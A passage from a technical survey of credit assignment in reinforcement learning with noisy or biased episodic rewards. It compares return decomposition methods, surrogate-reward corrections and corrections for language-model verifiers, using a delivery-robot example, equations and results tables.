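where $p_k^\pi$ is the probability of the action given the reward $k$ steps later. The important change is that the inner sum starts at $k = 0$ instead of $k = 1$. The missing −1 makes no difference, because it would multiply a sum of gradients that is always zero.

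For tasks with one step, their proof takes a single line. In a given state and with a given reward, COCOA's estimate still depends on which action the agent happened to take. R-HCA averages over all the actions that could have led to that reward, weighted by their probabilities. The law of total variance then gives

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat{g}_{\text{COCOA}}] = \operatorname{Var}[\hat{g}_{\text{R-HCA}}] + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}[\hat{g}_{\text{COCOA}} \mid S, R]\big]$$

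and the last term can't be negative.

Ramesh and colleagues illustrate this with two actions whose rewards average −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 5. When the agent chose each action half the time, the variance of the estimate was 5.99 with COCOA and 0.11 with R-HCA. After a reward of 5, COCOA's estimate is +2.5 or −2.5, depending on the action taken. R-HCA's estimate is +0.25 whichever action was taken, because about 55% of such rewards come from the better action.

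That 55% came from a perfect model. A real agent has to learn the model from the same noisy rewards, so reducing the variance 50-fold doesn't mean the agent needs 50 times fewer episodes.

The proof doesn't extend to every task. When rewards arrive at many steps, the noise in COCOA's immediate term can offset noise in the later rewards, which gives COCOA the lower variance. When the only reward comes at the end, R-HCA never has the higher variance, but the two methods differ only at the last action. For the delivery robot's hand-written score, the improvement over COCOA therefore affects one action in 100.

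The experiments use tasks with noisy intermediate rewards. In the first task, only the opening action matters, and it earns +0.02 or −0.02 at the end of a 50-step episode. Every earlier step gives a reward of −0.08 or +0.12 at random. COCOA learned much more slowly than R-HCA even when both had exact hindsight probabilities. With learned probabilities, R-HCA was still the fastest, followed by COCOA, and both beat the actor-critic methods. Meulemans and colleagues had tested COCOA on a similar key-and-door task, but that task had no noisy reward at the step where the agent picks up the key, so the problem was less visible.

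In the second task, the agent moves a paddle to catch a falling fruit and, after 39 steps, receives +1 for a catch or −1 for a miss. The paddle freezes after the first $L$ steps, and each step before the last gives a random reward of $+\kappa$ or $-\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1.5$, the sum of these random rewards has a standard deviation of about 9. R-HCA did well at this noise level for every $L$, while the actor-critic failed almost entirely when the paddle froze after 4 steps and became competitive only when the agent could move the paddle until the end. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the actor-critic was the best method at nearly every $L$.

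The actor-critic was also slightly faster at balancing a pole, and far better at landing a simulated spacecraft, where the reward at each step combines speed, tilt and contact with the ground. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that such mixed rewards make it hard to infer which action was responsible for a reward. The hindsight model must also keep learning as the policy changes, because the probability that an action preceded a reward depends on how often the agent takes that action. On this evidence, R-HCA is worth using when a decision and its result are far apart and the rewards in between are very noisy.

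### Errors that leave no trace

None of these baselines can remove a rating error that has no connection to anything on record. Suppose the recipient's mood shifts the score by $\eta$, with variance $\sigma^2$, and nothing in the episode reveals the mood. For any baseline $b(\tau)$ that uses the record of the episode but not the score itself,

$$\operatorname{Var}[\tilde{R} - b(\tau)] = \operatorname{Var}[R(\tau) - b(\tau)] + \sigma^2$$

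Even a baseline that predicted the deserved score exactly would not reduce $\sigma^2$, and the error would still affect all 100 actions. CCA-PG succeeded in the number-matching task because the feedback vector contained the noise.

COCOA's weights can limit how far such an error spreads. If the lift is the only choice that affects the score, perfect weights are zero for the corridor steps. The error then reaches only the credit for the lift choice and for the last action, where the score counts as an immediate reward. R-HCA would also remove the error from the last action's credit, but the credit for the lift would still contain it.

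A baseline that uses the score itself can go further in principle. *Quantile Credit Assignment* (Mesnard, Chen and colleagues, 2023) learns the distribution of returns for each action and uses it to estimate how lucky an episode was. Suppose the right lift earns 0.8 on average and the wrong one 0.6, the robot picks each half the time, and ratings have a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot takes the right lift and scores 0.7, which is at the 16th percentile for that lift. The 16th percentile for the wrong lift is 0.5, so the baseline is the average of the two scores, 0.6. The right lift therefore gets a credit of +0.1, which is exactly its advantage, with no rating error left in it.

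But anyone who knew both distributions would already know that the right lift is better by 0.2. In practice, a network has to learn the distributions from the same faulty ratings. An ordinary baseline keeps the gradient unbiased even when it is inaccurate, but this one guarantees that only if the distributions are exact.

Subtracting the score of a second run doesn't remove the error either. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), two language models solve problems together, and the first model's credit is their joint reward minus the reward the second earns alone. The solo attempt is sampled independently of the first model's output, so its reward is a valid baseline. But the subtraction cancels only errors common to both attempts, so if a verifier makes independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$ on each, the difference has an error variance of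 $2\sigma^2$.

Other methods for language models skip the second run and have a model estimate how the episode would have gone with a different action. Zhang cautions that knowing the outcome isn't enough to separate luck from what the action contributed.

A valid baseline also does not remove bias, such as the excess reward for deliveries through the lobby. Adding the route to the baseline would break the independence condition and subtract the lobby's real benefits along with the excess.

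The operator can sometimes arrange for random errors to leave a trace. If the same recipient rates four other robots that afternoon, those ratings reflect the same mood, and this robot's actions can't affect them, so the baseline can include them. Suppose the mood contributes a variance of 0.01 to each rating, and other factors contribute another 0.01. If all these variations are independent and Gaussian, the best estimate of the mood from the four ratings has an error variance of 0.002, a fifth of the mood's variance.

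## Splitting the episodic reward into step rewards

The effects of moods on the episodic reward average out over many episodes, even when the moods leave no trace, while the effects of the robot's actions remain. *Return decomposition* relies on this to learn step rewards that add up to the episodic reward. The agent then trains on them instead of the episodic reward.

### A regression with noisy labels

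In the basic version, each episode is one example in a regression. The label is the score $\tilde{R}(\tau)$, and a model $\hat{r}_\phi(s,a)$ predicts a reward for each step. Training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ to minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\tilde{R}(\tau) - \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat{r}_\phi(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

If the score's error averages to zero for every kind of run and has variance $\sigma^2$, this equals the loss for exact scores plus $\sigma^2$. The extra term doesn't depend on $\phi$, so with unlimited data the noisy scores lead to the same step rewards as exact ones. With a limited number of episodes, the step rewards fit some of the noise.

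Suppose the operator scores deliveries out of 100 points, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 5. The robot sometimes backs into a side corridor to let somebody pass, and the number of times it does so varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2. If this number is unrelated to anything else that affects the score, then after $K$ runs the estimated reward for backing up has a standard error of

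$$\frac{5}{2\sqrt{K}}$$

which is 0.25 points after 100 runs. REINFORCE would instead add each run's whole error, typically 5 points, to the credit of every action in that run. But the 0.25-point error recurs every time the robot backs up, in every later episode. More episodes help only if the operator refits the model to their scores.

The estimate is worse if the number of times the robot backs up is correlated with something else. If its correlation with the number of sharp turns is 0.9, the standard error grows from 0.25 to 0.57. If the robot always beeps before it backs up, the model can estimate only the combined value of the two actions. And if the robot backs up exactly three times on every 100-step run, the model can't learn the value of backing up from any number of scores. It can give backing up any reward and still fit the scores by shifting the rewards for the other steps. The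 error becomes visible only when the robot changes its policy and backs up less often.

Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, restate a guarantee for this kind of regression that Efroni, Merlis and Mannor proved in 2021. Let $N$ be the number of possible state–action pairs, and let the vector $h_k$ list how often each pair occurred in episode $k$. The regression uses the matrix $A = \lambda I + \sum_k h_k h_k^\top$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant that keeps the solution stable. With probability of at least $1 - \delta/10$, the error in the estimated rewards after $K$ episodes satisfies

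$$\sqrt{(r - \hat{r})^\top A\,(r - \hat{r})} \leq \sqrt{\frac{HN}{4}\log\frac{1 + KH^2/\lambda}{\delta/10}} + \sqrt{\lambda N}$$

The matrix $A$ gives more weight to combinations of steps that appeared often in the episodes, so the guarantee is tight for those and loose for combinations the robot rarely tried. The guarantee allows for random errors in the step rewards, provided that each reward stays between 0 and 1. Under this condition, if the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error over 100 steps is at most 5, as in the example.

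The algorithm behind the guarantee picks the policy with the highest predicted score plus a bonus for poorly measured combinations of steps. Over $K$ episodes, its total shortfall compared with the best policy is at most of the order of

$$H N \sqrt{K}\, \log\frac{KH}{\delta}$$

If the robot has 50 possible positions and 4 actions, $N$ is 200. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the average shortfall drops below 10% of the highest possible score after $(200/0.1)^2$, or 4 million, episodes. This is an upper bound, and far fewer may be enough. Comparing policies this way also requires knowing how often each one would visit each state, which means knowing how the building works.

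### Even shares and random subsets

The regression is hard to use on large tasks, and researchers have proposed several variants. To compare them, suppose only one choice matters, the lift at step 12. The right lift leads to a score of 0.8 and the wrong one to 0.6, and nothing later in the run shows which lift the robot took. Plain least squares then gives the two choices at step 12 rewards that differ by 0.2, and each of the other 99 steps gets the same reward in every run.

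In *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, Gangwani, Zhou and Peng give every step in an episode an equal share of the score, then average the shares over all the episodes that contain that step. This requires no regression. In the example, choosing the right lift receives $0.8/100$ and choosing the wrong one $0.6/100$, a difference of 0.002. In practice, they skip the division and rescale the scores to between 0 and 1, using the highest and lowest scores so far. If the scores have no fixed limits, one extreme score can therefore compress the others into a narrow range.

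Averaging episode scores reduces random error, by a factor of 5 for a step that occurs in 25 episodes. This works in small tasks, where steps repeat. In the version for continuous states, each stored step keeps the score of the single episode it came from, and the method relies on the critic's network to average the scores.

The method also rewards steps that merely accompany success. Suppose the robot takes each of two lifts half the time, and passes a certain window on 90% of runs with the right lift and 10% of runs with the wrong one. Runs that pass the window score 0.78 on average and the others score 0.62, so passing it appears to add 0.16 points, although it has no effect. A regression that includes both steps would give the window no credit, but its estimates would be about 1.7 times as uncertain as if the steps were uncorrelated.

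Gangwani and colleagues tested the method on a 50-by-50 grid, where the only reward was the negative of the agent's final distance from the goal. Q-learning did better with the averaged shares than with the original reward. After 15,000 episodes, the shares pointed in sensible directions along the diagonal from start to goal but were imprecise in the far corners, which the agent did not need to visit.

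Ren and colleagues developed a method between least squares and equal shares, called *randomized return decomposition*. The model sees only a random subset of $M$ steps from each episode, and the sum of its rewards for those steps, multiplied by $H/M$, has to match the score. On average, this is the ordinary regression loss plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) + \mathbb{E}\Big[H^2\, \operatorname{Var}_t[\hat{r}_\phi(s_t, a_t)]\; \frac{1}{M}\Big(1 - \frac{M-1}{H-1}\Big)\Big]$$

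The penalty uses the variance over the steps of one episode, so it favours rewards that change little from step to step. The penalty is zero if the subset is the whole episode. With $M = 1$, the best solution is the average equal share.

In the lift example, minimizing this loss gives a difference of $0.2\,M/H$ between the two lifts, which is 0.02 instead of 0.2 with subsets of 10 steps. The right lift still gets more credit, but a single decisive step gets much less than it should. If the corridors look different after each lift, the model can spread the credit over the later steps with little added penalty. The total is then about right, but the agent has to pass the credit back to step 12 itself.

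The method generally learned faster than four earlier methods on simulated walking robots and ended with better policies, using subsets of 64 steps from episodes of up to 1,000. It also outperformed a variant without the penalty in most tasks. Larger subsets brought little further benefit except on HalfCheetah.

### Differences between predicted scores

Another approach is to predict the final score at every step and use the change in the prediction as the step's reward. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this idea and the term "return decomposition". In the lift example, the predicted score is 0.7 until step 12 and then rises to 0.8 or falls to 0.6, so step 12 receives +0.1 or −0.1 and the corridor steps receive nothing.

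Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that if the step rewards in every episode add up to the original score, the best policies stay the same, however badly the rewards are distributed. They call a distribution optimal if, after any action, the expected sum of the rewards still to come is zero. For a reward paid at the end, this requires the expected step reward to be

$$Q^\pi(s_t, a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

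The agent can then judge an action by its immediate reward alone, apart from an offset that depends only on the state. Because $Q^\pi$ depends on the policy, the optimal distribution changes as the agent learns.

The theory allows the method to distribute either the observed score or the expected score for that run. Distributing the expected score removes the effect of the recipient's mood to the extent that the predictions are accurate. That effect remains in the step rewards if the method distributes the observed score.

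Errors in the predictions also partly cancel. Suppose each prediction has an independent error of variance $v$. Each step reward is the difference between two predictions, so its error has variance $2v$. The sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end is the last prediction minus the one just before step $t$, so its error variance is also $2v$, even if the sum covers 100 steps.

A prediction model can also use records of outside events. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a watch repairer whose delivery costs depend partly on the brand of watch and partly on the weather. A model trained on past deliveries can attribute some of the cost to the weather, which makes the cost due to the brand easier to estimate.

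On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than Monte Carlo methods and exponentially faster than TD(λ). It also raised PPO's scores on Atari games, most clearly in games with delayed rewards. It did less well on simulated robots, where Ren and colleagues found their own method better. They argue that predicting the return of a long episode is a hard optimization problem and needs data from the current policy.

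Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, combine prediction with addition. Their method, Diaster, cuts an episode at a random step $c$ and trains a recurrent network $f$ so that its values for the two parts add up to the score:

$$f(\tau_{1:c}) + f(\tau_{c+1:H}) \approx R(\tau)$$

The reward for step $t$ is the change in $f$ when that step is added to the first part. This change can depend on everything the robot did before, so a second network learns its average for each state and action. When Lin and colleagues left out this network, performance fell in all four tasks they tried.

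Diaster beat RUDDER on all seven simulated robot tasks. It learned faster than equal shares and randomized return decomposition on most of them, but was slightly behind both at making a humanoid stand up. One or five cuts worked best. Diaster did poorly with no cuts, when the network only predicts the score, and with a cut at every step, when the method is ordinary regression.

Lin and colleagues point out that each episode can be cut in many ways, which produces more training examples. The extra examples don't provide more information about a noisy score, because all the examples from one episode contain the same error.

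### Uncertainty and prior knowledge

A model could also estimate how reliable each step reward is. In Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, the model predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for every step. To train step $i$, the method samples rewards for all the other steps, subtracts them from the score, and treats the remainder $\tilde{r}_i$ as an observation of step $i$'s reward. The loss is

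$$\log \sigma_i + \frac{(\tilde{r}_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

A large $\sigma_i$ lowers the weight of the squared error, and the logarithm keeps the model from making every $\sigma_i$ large. If all the standard deviations are fixed at 1 and the method uses means instead of samples, it becomes ordinary regression.

Xiao and Jiao expect the larger $\sigma_i$ in noisy regions to prevent overfitting. But each step's remainder contains the error of the whole episode, so one bad rating makes every step look equally unreliable. If a 100-step episode has a typical error of 0.1 and all steps share one standard deviation, the expected loss is lowest when that standard deviation is 0.1, even though independent errors of 0.01 per step would produce the same total error. The method can still learn that some kinds of episode have noisier scores than others.

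Xiao and Jiao report that on six simulated tasks their method generally beat randomized return decomposition, the only method they compared it with. They didn't test it with noisy scores. They attribute the improvement to correlations between the rewards of neighbouring steps, but didn't run the method on the tasks where they had found almost no such correlation.

Qu and colleagues instead reduce what the model has to learn. Their method, LaRe, uses the language model GPT-4o to write a short program that calculates a few relevant quantities from the state and action. For a humanoid that has to stand up, the quantities included torso height, joint speed and motor force. A small network then turns these quantities into step rewards that add up to the score.

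On the standing task, this reduced the input from 376 numbers to about 6. The average correlation between an input and the simulator's true step reward rose from 0.20 to 0.49. LaRe outperformed the other return decomposition methods on the four single-robot tasks and, on some tasks, outperformed agents trained on the true step rewards. Qu and colleagues think this is because the program also accounted for stability, which the true reward left out.

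They also prove that the guarantees for least squares improve if the true reward depends only on the calculated quantities, because $N$ can then be the number of distinct values those quantities take instead of the number of state–action pairs. If the delivery robot's reward depends on 20 kinds of step instead of 200, the estimated number of episodes falls from 4 million to 40,000. But if the program leaves out something that matters, such as jolts to the parcel, collecting more scores can't recover it.

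The method also shifts some of the designer's work to describing the task and the state. Qu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a task description, which mentioned avoiding excessive force, and an explanation of what the numbers in the state meant. They took this information from the simulator's documentation, but an operator with a new robot would have to write it. The generated programs also need checking. Without an automatic check that sent error messages back to GPT-4o, at most 40% of them ran.

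### Reasoning segments and turns

A language model's reasoning usually gets a single reward at the end, so the same ideas apply. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) adapts RUDDER to this case. It splits the reasoning into segments, using line breaks and the model's uncertainty about the next token. After each segment, it measures the probability the model would give the reference answer if the model had to answer immediately. If that probability rises from 0.15 to 0.60 during one segment and falls to 0.55 during the next, the first segment contributes +0.45 and the second −0.05.

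A segment can also be useful without immediately making the answer likely, so the method adds the change in the probability of a reference solution and then rescales the totals. The method needs no second network or extra sampled answers because the language model evaluates existing text.

Ielanskyi and colleagues show that this estimate of a segment's value is biased downwards, because it leaves out every correct solution that isn't in the reference set. The bias could be large for problems that have several very different solutions. If the reference answer is wrong, a segment also gets credit for moving the model towards the wrong answer. And if the algorithm uses these estimates to divide the final verdict's credit among the segments, a flipped verdict reverses the credit for every segment.

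ProCredit, another 2026 method, replaces the predicted score with a measured one by rerunning the task's acceptance checks after each of the agent's turns. Suppose a programming task has ten checks, and the reward for a turn is the change in the share that pass. If one check fails by chance after turn 5 and passes again after turn 6, turn 5 loses 0.1 and turn 6 gains 0.1. The two errors cancel in the credit of any earlier turn that counts both rewards, but not if the algorithm credits each turn with only its own reward.

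Rerunning a check doesn't help if the check is wrong, like the software tests that require one particular function name. Intermediate checks can also penalize good work, for example when an agent has to take a program apart before fixing it. The agent regains the points when the program works again, but this offsets the penalty on the earlier turn only if that turn's credit includes later rewards.

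### Scores that are not sums

Most of these methods assume that the score is roughly a sum of step rewards. Suppose a delivery earns 1 if the parcel arrives both intact and on time, and 0 otherwise. If each happens on half the runs, independently, the best additive fit is

$$-0.25 + 0.5\,[\text{intact}] + 0.5\,[\text{on time}]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A broken parcel that arrives on time gets 0.25 instead of 0.

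This can make the worse policy score higher. Suppose the robot is always on time when it drives fast, but only 45% of parcels survive. When it drives carefully, it is on time 70% of the time and, independently, 70% of parcels survive. The careful policy has the higher true score (0.49 against 0.45), but the fast one scores higher under the fitted rewards (0.475 against 0.45).

Refitting reduces the problem. In this example, the fitted reward for arriving on time equals the current probability that the parcel is intact, which is what a small improvement in punctuality is worth. The fitted rewards therefore correctly indicate which small changes would improve the policy that produced the data. They are less reliable for large changes, or when the model learns from stored episodes of much older policies, as in most of these methods.

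RUDDER's predictions don't depend on the assumption. If the parcel breaks at step 30, the predicted score falls to zero there, and lateness after that doesn't lower it further. Diaster splits the episode into two parts and allows each to have any value, but the two values still have to sum to the episodic reward.

An additive model can match this score exactly if the final state shows both the parcel's condition and the time. It can give the whole score to the last step and zero to the others, but then the agent still gets only one reward, at the end. Ren and colleagues warn of solutions like this, which minimize the loss but do little to guide the agent. Their penalty on uneven rewards is large for this solution.

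### Noise that becomes false credit

With 100 steps for every score, a flexible network can match the scores, including their errors, in many different ways. Suppose a recipient in a bad mood gives a rating that is 0.1 too low for the episode in which the robot first passes a red trolley. The network can match this rating by assigning a reward of −0.1 to the step where the robot passes the trolley. The robot then loses 0.1 whenever it passes the trolley in later episodes, until other scores correct the mistake.

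For ordinary least squares, there is a simple formula for how much of the noise gets through. If the model has $p$ independent parameters and trains on $K$ episodes, the totals it predicts for those episodes contain random error with an average variance of

$$\frac{p}{K}\,\sigma^2$$

With 20 parameters and 1,000 episodes, 2% of the noise variance remains. With 500 parameters, half of it remains, and with 1,000 the model reproduces every error. Neural networks don't follow this formula exactly, but it explains why restrictions on the model can help. Ren and colleagues' penalty and LaRe's short list of quantities both make the model less able to fit the noise, but also less able to capture real differences between steps, such as the choice of lift.

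The published comparisons don't show how well these restrictions work on noisy scores. The main robot experiments by Ren, Lin, Qu, Xiao and Jiao, and their colleagues all used exact sums of the simulator's step rewards. Gangwani and colleagues' grid experiment used the final distance, which was also exact. The most direct test is still the InferNet experiment on Atari games, where noise reduced performance by about the same proportion whether agents used inferred rewards or the delayed score.

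Biased scores are a different problem, because a good fit preserves the bias. If the operator's rule overrates deliveries through the lobby, the regression assigns the excess reward to the steps that lead there. The original score spread that excess over 100 actions. With the excess concentrated on a few of them, the robot may learn sooner to use the lobby.

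## Correcting or smoothing the reward before learning from it

An operator who knows how the scores go wrong can correct them before credit assignment. If the camera marks 20% of good deliveries as failures and 10% of bad ones as successes, the operator can adjust the scores so that they are right on average. If the errors already average to zero, the operator can reduce the noise by replacing each score with an average over similar cases.

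### Surrogate rewards

Wang and colleagues correct flipped outcomes by giving the agent a *surrogate reward* in place of the observed one. Suppose a good outcome is worth $r_+$ and a bad one $r_-$, and the false-negative and false-positive rates $e_+$ and $e_-$ are known. The surrogate is

$$\hat{R} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(1-e_-)\,r_+ - e_+\,r_-}{1-e_+-e_-} & \text{if the observed reward is } r_+ \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-e_+)\,r_- - e_-\,r_+}{1-e_+-e_-} & \text{if the observed reward is } r_- \end{cases}$$

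For the camera, with $r_+ = 1$ and $r_- = 0$, a pass becomes $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.286$ and a fail becomes $-0.1/0.7 \approx -0.143$.

To show that the surrogate is unbiased, take a run that deserved $r_+$. The agent observes $r_+$ with probability $1-e_+$ and $r_-$ with probability $e_+$. In the average, the two terms in $r_-$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{R} \mid r_+] = \frac{(1-e_+)(1-e_-) - e_+e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}\; r_+ = r_+$$

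The same calculation works for a run that deserved $r_-$. With the camera's error rates, a good delivery gets $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$ on average, and a bad one gets $0.1 \times 1.286 - 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0$.

The method extends to scores with several levels, as long as the operator knows how often each level is misrecorded as each of the others. Suppose the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the only error is that 20% of perfect deliveries get 0.5 instead of 1. The surrogate for an observed 1 is 1.125, because $0.8 \times 1.125 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1$, and the surrogates for 0 and 0.5 are the scores themselves.

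The correction increases the variance. For pass-or-fail rewards, the surrogate is the verdict minus a constant, divided by $1-e_+-e_-$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat{R}] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}[\tilde{R}]}{(1-e_+-e_-)^2}$$

For the camera, if half the deliveries are good, the variance roughly doubles, from 0.25 with exact verdicts to about 0.51 with the surrogates. If the two error rates add up to 0.9, the correction multiplies the variance by 100. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards still converges to the best policy. For a related algorithm, their upper bound on the number of samples grows by the same factor, $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$.

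### Estimating the rates

Wang and colleagues estimate unknown rates by majority vote. The agent records every reward it observes for a given action in a given state and assumes the most common one is correct. If an action earned nine passes and three fails, the algorithm counts the three fails as false negatives.

This only works if the same action in the same state always deserves the same reward. A route that succeeds on 75% of days produces the same record as one that always succeeds but whose camera misses 25% of successes. A whole 100-step delivery also almost never repeats exactly, so the operator would need another method for an episodic score, such as inspecting a random sample of the parcels by hand.

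The experiments, published in 2020, gave a reward at every step. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns +1 per step, for up to 200 steps. The noise turned some of these rewards into −1. The table gives average scores for Q-learning and dueling DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

| Algorithm | Noise weight | Observed rewards | Surrogates, known rates | Surrogates, estimated rates |
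|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.1 | 170 | 166 | 182 |
| Q-learning | 0.3 | 135 | 149 | 161 |
| Q-learning | 0.7 | 57 | 178 | 172 |
| Dueling DQN | 0.1 | 188 | 181 | 186 |
| Dueling DQN | 0.3 | 169 | 199 | 200 |
| Dueling DQN | 0.7 | 12 | 195 | 191 |

For symmetric noise with two reward levels, the weight is the probability of a flip. At 0.3, the average reward for a step is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, so the best policy is still to keep the pole up. At 0.7, the average is −0.4, so the best policy is to drop the pole as soon as possible. A majority vote should also fail at that noise level, because most of the recorded rewards are wrong. The good results with estimated rates are therefore hard to explain if the noise actually flipped 70% of the rewards.

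With PPO, surrogate rewards based on estimated noise rates raised the total score across five Atari games by 84.6% at a noise weight of 0.1 and by 80.8% at 0.3. Games with high scores dominate these totals. At 0.3, Carnival alone accounted for about 70% of the gain, while Phoenix stayed about the same and Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

### When the correction only rescales the gradient

CartPole gives a reward at every step, whereas the delivery robot's camera gives one per episode. Suppose the robot makes four deliveries and the camera marks two as passes. Subtracting the group's average gives each pass a credit of +0.5 and each fail −0.5. With surrogate rewards, the average is 0.571 and the credits are +0.714 and −0.714. Every credit has grown by a factor of $1/0.7$, so the gradient points in the same direction. The noise has grown by the same factor, so the robot needs as many episodes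 as before.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor and gives +1 and −1 either way. Cai and colleagues point out this problem in an appendix and avoid dividing by the current group's standard deviation when they apply their corrections.

The correction does make a difference when error rates vary between tasks. Suppose the robot trains equally often in two buildings, and a new habit raises its success rate by 10 percentage points in the first but lowers it by 4 in the second, so the habit is worth learning overall. If camera errors shrink these changes to 30% of their true size in the first building and 90% in the second, the observed pass rates change by +3 and −3.6 points, and training discourages the habit. Correcting each building's verdicts with that building's error rates restores the true changes.

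When a reward arrives at every step and the agent influences how long the episode lasts, as in CartPole, false positives favour longer episodes. Surrogate rewards remove this incentive because they average zero on every step that deserved no reward.

Finally, the size of the reward matters if developers penalize a model for drifting from its original version. In the earlier example, flips lowered the best policy's accuracy from 93% to 55% at a penalty weight of 0.25. Surrogate rewards would restore the accuracy to 93%, but so would lowering the weight to 0.1.

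### Correcting verifiers of language models

Cai and colleagues adapted surrogate rewards to language-model training under the name *backward correction*. They also proposed a *forward correction*, which requires only the false-negative rate. It multiplies the score vectors of an accepted answer by $e_+$ and those of a rejected answer by $e_+ - 1$. With $e_+ = 0.2$ and $e_- = 0.1$, the average weights are

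$$\text{correct answer: } 0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$$

$$\text{wrong answer: } 0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$$

Correct answers therefore get no push on average, and wrong ones get a downward push. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to one, making wrong answers less likely makes correct ones more likely.

The forward weight is the observed reward minus a constant baseline, $1 - e_+$. Any other constant would give the same average gradient in plain REINFORCE. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the constant does affect GRPO, which clips its updates and uses small batches. For example, if the checker rejects all eight answers in a group, ordinary GRPO gives each a credit of zero, while the forward correction gives each −0.8. An improvement over GRPO may therefore come partly from the new baseline rather than from knowing the error rate.

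To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they use TinyV, a small language model, to recheck a random tenth of the rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600. If TinyV overturns 10 of the 60 rejections it rechecks, there are an estimated 100 false negatives in total, and the estimated rate is $100/(400+100) = 20\%$. This assumes that every answer the checker accepts is correct and that TinyV is right when it overturns a rejection.

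The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on six maths benchmarks. "Appeals" means that TinyV's second opinions changed the rewards.

| Model | Before training | Checker alone | With appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
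| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The full method beat the checker alone by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The appeals by themselves lowered the average for three of the four models. When Cai and colleagues gave the models eight attempts per problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, the full method was better for two models and slightly worse for the other two.

Both corrections did much better with the simulated checker whose error rates depended on the answer's format. The small Qwen model's average, which had fallen to 17.6% without a correction, reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. This is more than the theory predicts. A correction that uses the same rates for every format gives the same reward to all accepted answers, so it can't remove the incentive to use formats that the checker accepts more often. Gupta and Joshi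 note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, and a constant correction doesn't change which answers the verifier accepts. The gain may instead come from the different baseline and from not dividing by the group's standard deviation.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) later found less benefit, with neither correction bringing a significant improvement when the errors depended on the question. A wrong answer key is an extreme case, because the checker then rejects every correct answer to that question, even if it is reliable on others. Correcting for the average error rate across the dataset can't fix this. On a truly noisy dataset, two methods for stabilizing training, adaptive clipping and dynamic sampling, also failed to beat ordinary GRPO.

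*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) divides wrong answer keys into two types by whether the model ever produces the wrong answer. If it never does, no answer matches the key, so the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. If it sometimes does, training reinforces the mistake. The paper's proposed method, Online Label Refinement, targets the wrong keys themselves rather than the overall error rates.

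### Learning the average reward

If the noise averages to zero, the operator doesn't need to know its size to reduce it. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the reward at each step, then trained the agent on the prediction instead of the observed reward. If a table replaces the network, the prediction is the average of the $N$ rewards observed so far in the same situation, and averaging cuts the variance of independent noise to $1/N$ of its original value.

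They tested the method with three kinds of noise: adding Gaussian noise to every reward, replacing some rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1, and setting some rewards to zero. The table gives the average gain over the better of two standard agents, as a percentage of the gap between that agent and a random policy.

| Noise | Four simulated robots | Six Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8% | −9% |
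| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.1 | +29% | +13% |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.4 | +176% | +633% |
| 10% of rewards random | +84% | +21% |
| 30% of rewards random | +184% | +286% |
| 80% (robots) or 75% (Atari) of rewards set to zero | +4% | +43% |

The largest percentages arise partly because noise left the standard agents scoring only slightly above a random policy. The raw scores still show a large benefit in some games. In Breakout, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 cut the best standard agent's score from 275 to 11, while the agent with predicted rewards fell only from 271 to 210. In Pong, no agent did much better than random at that noise level.

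Predicting rewards hurt performance when the rewards were exact. In Qbert, for example, the agent with predicted rewards scored 4,639 without noise, while the best standard agent scored 7,332. Prediction also helped little on the robots when 60–80% of the rewards were zero, although it roughly doubled performance by the same measure at 95%. Romoff and colleagues suspect that the network has trouble learning from data that are mostly zeros. The variance of the critic's targets still fell by an average of 62.5% with this kind of noise, so steadier targets alone weren't enough to improve the policy.

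All three kinds of noise leave the best policy unchanged, because they either average to zero or shrink every reward by the same factor. When Wang and colleagues averaged flipped rewards, which are biased, on CartPole, the agents generally failed to reach the best policy. Combining averaging with surrogate rewards worked better, and in several cases improved on the surrogates alone.

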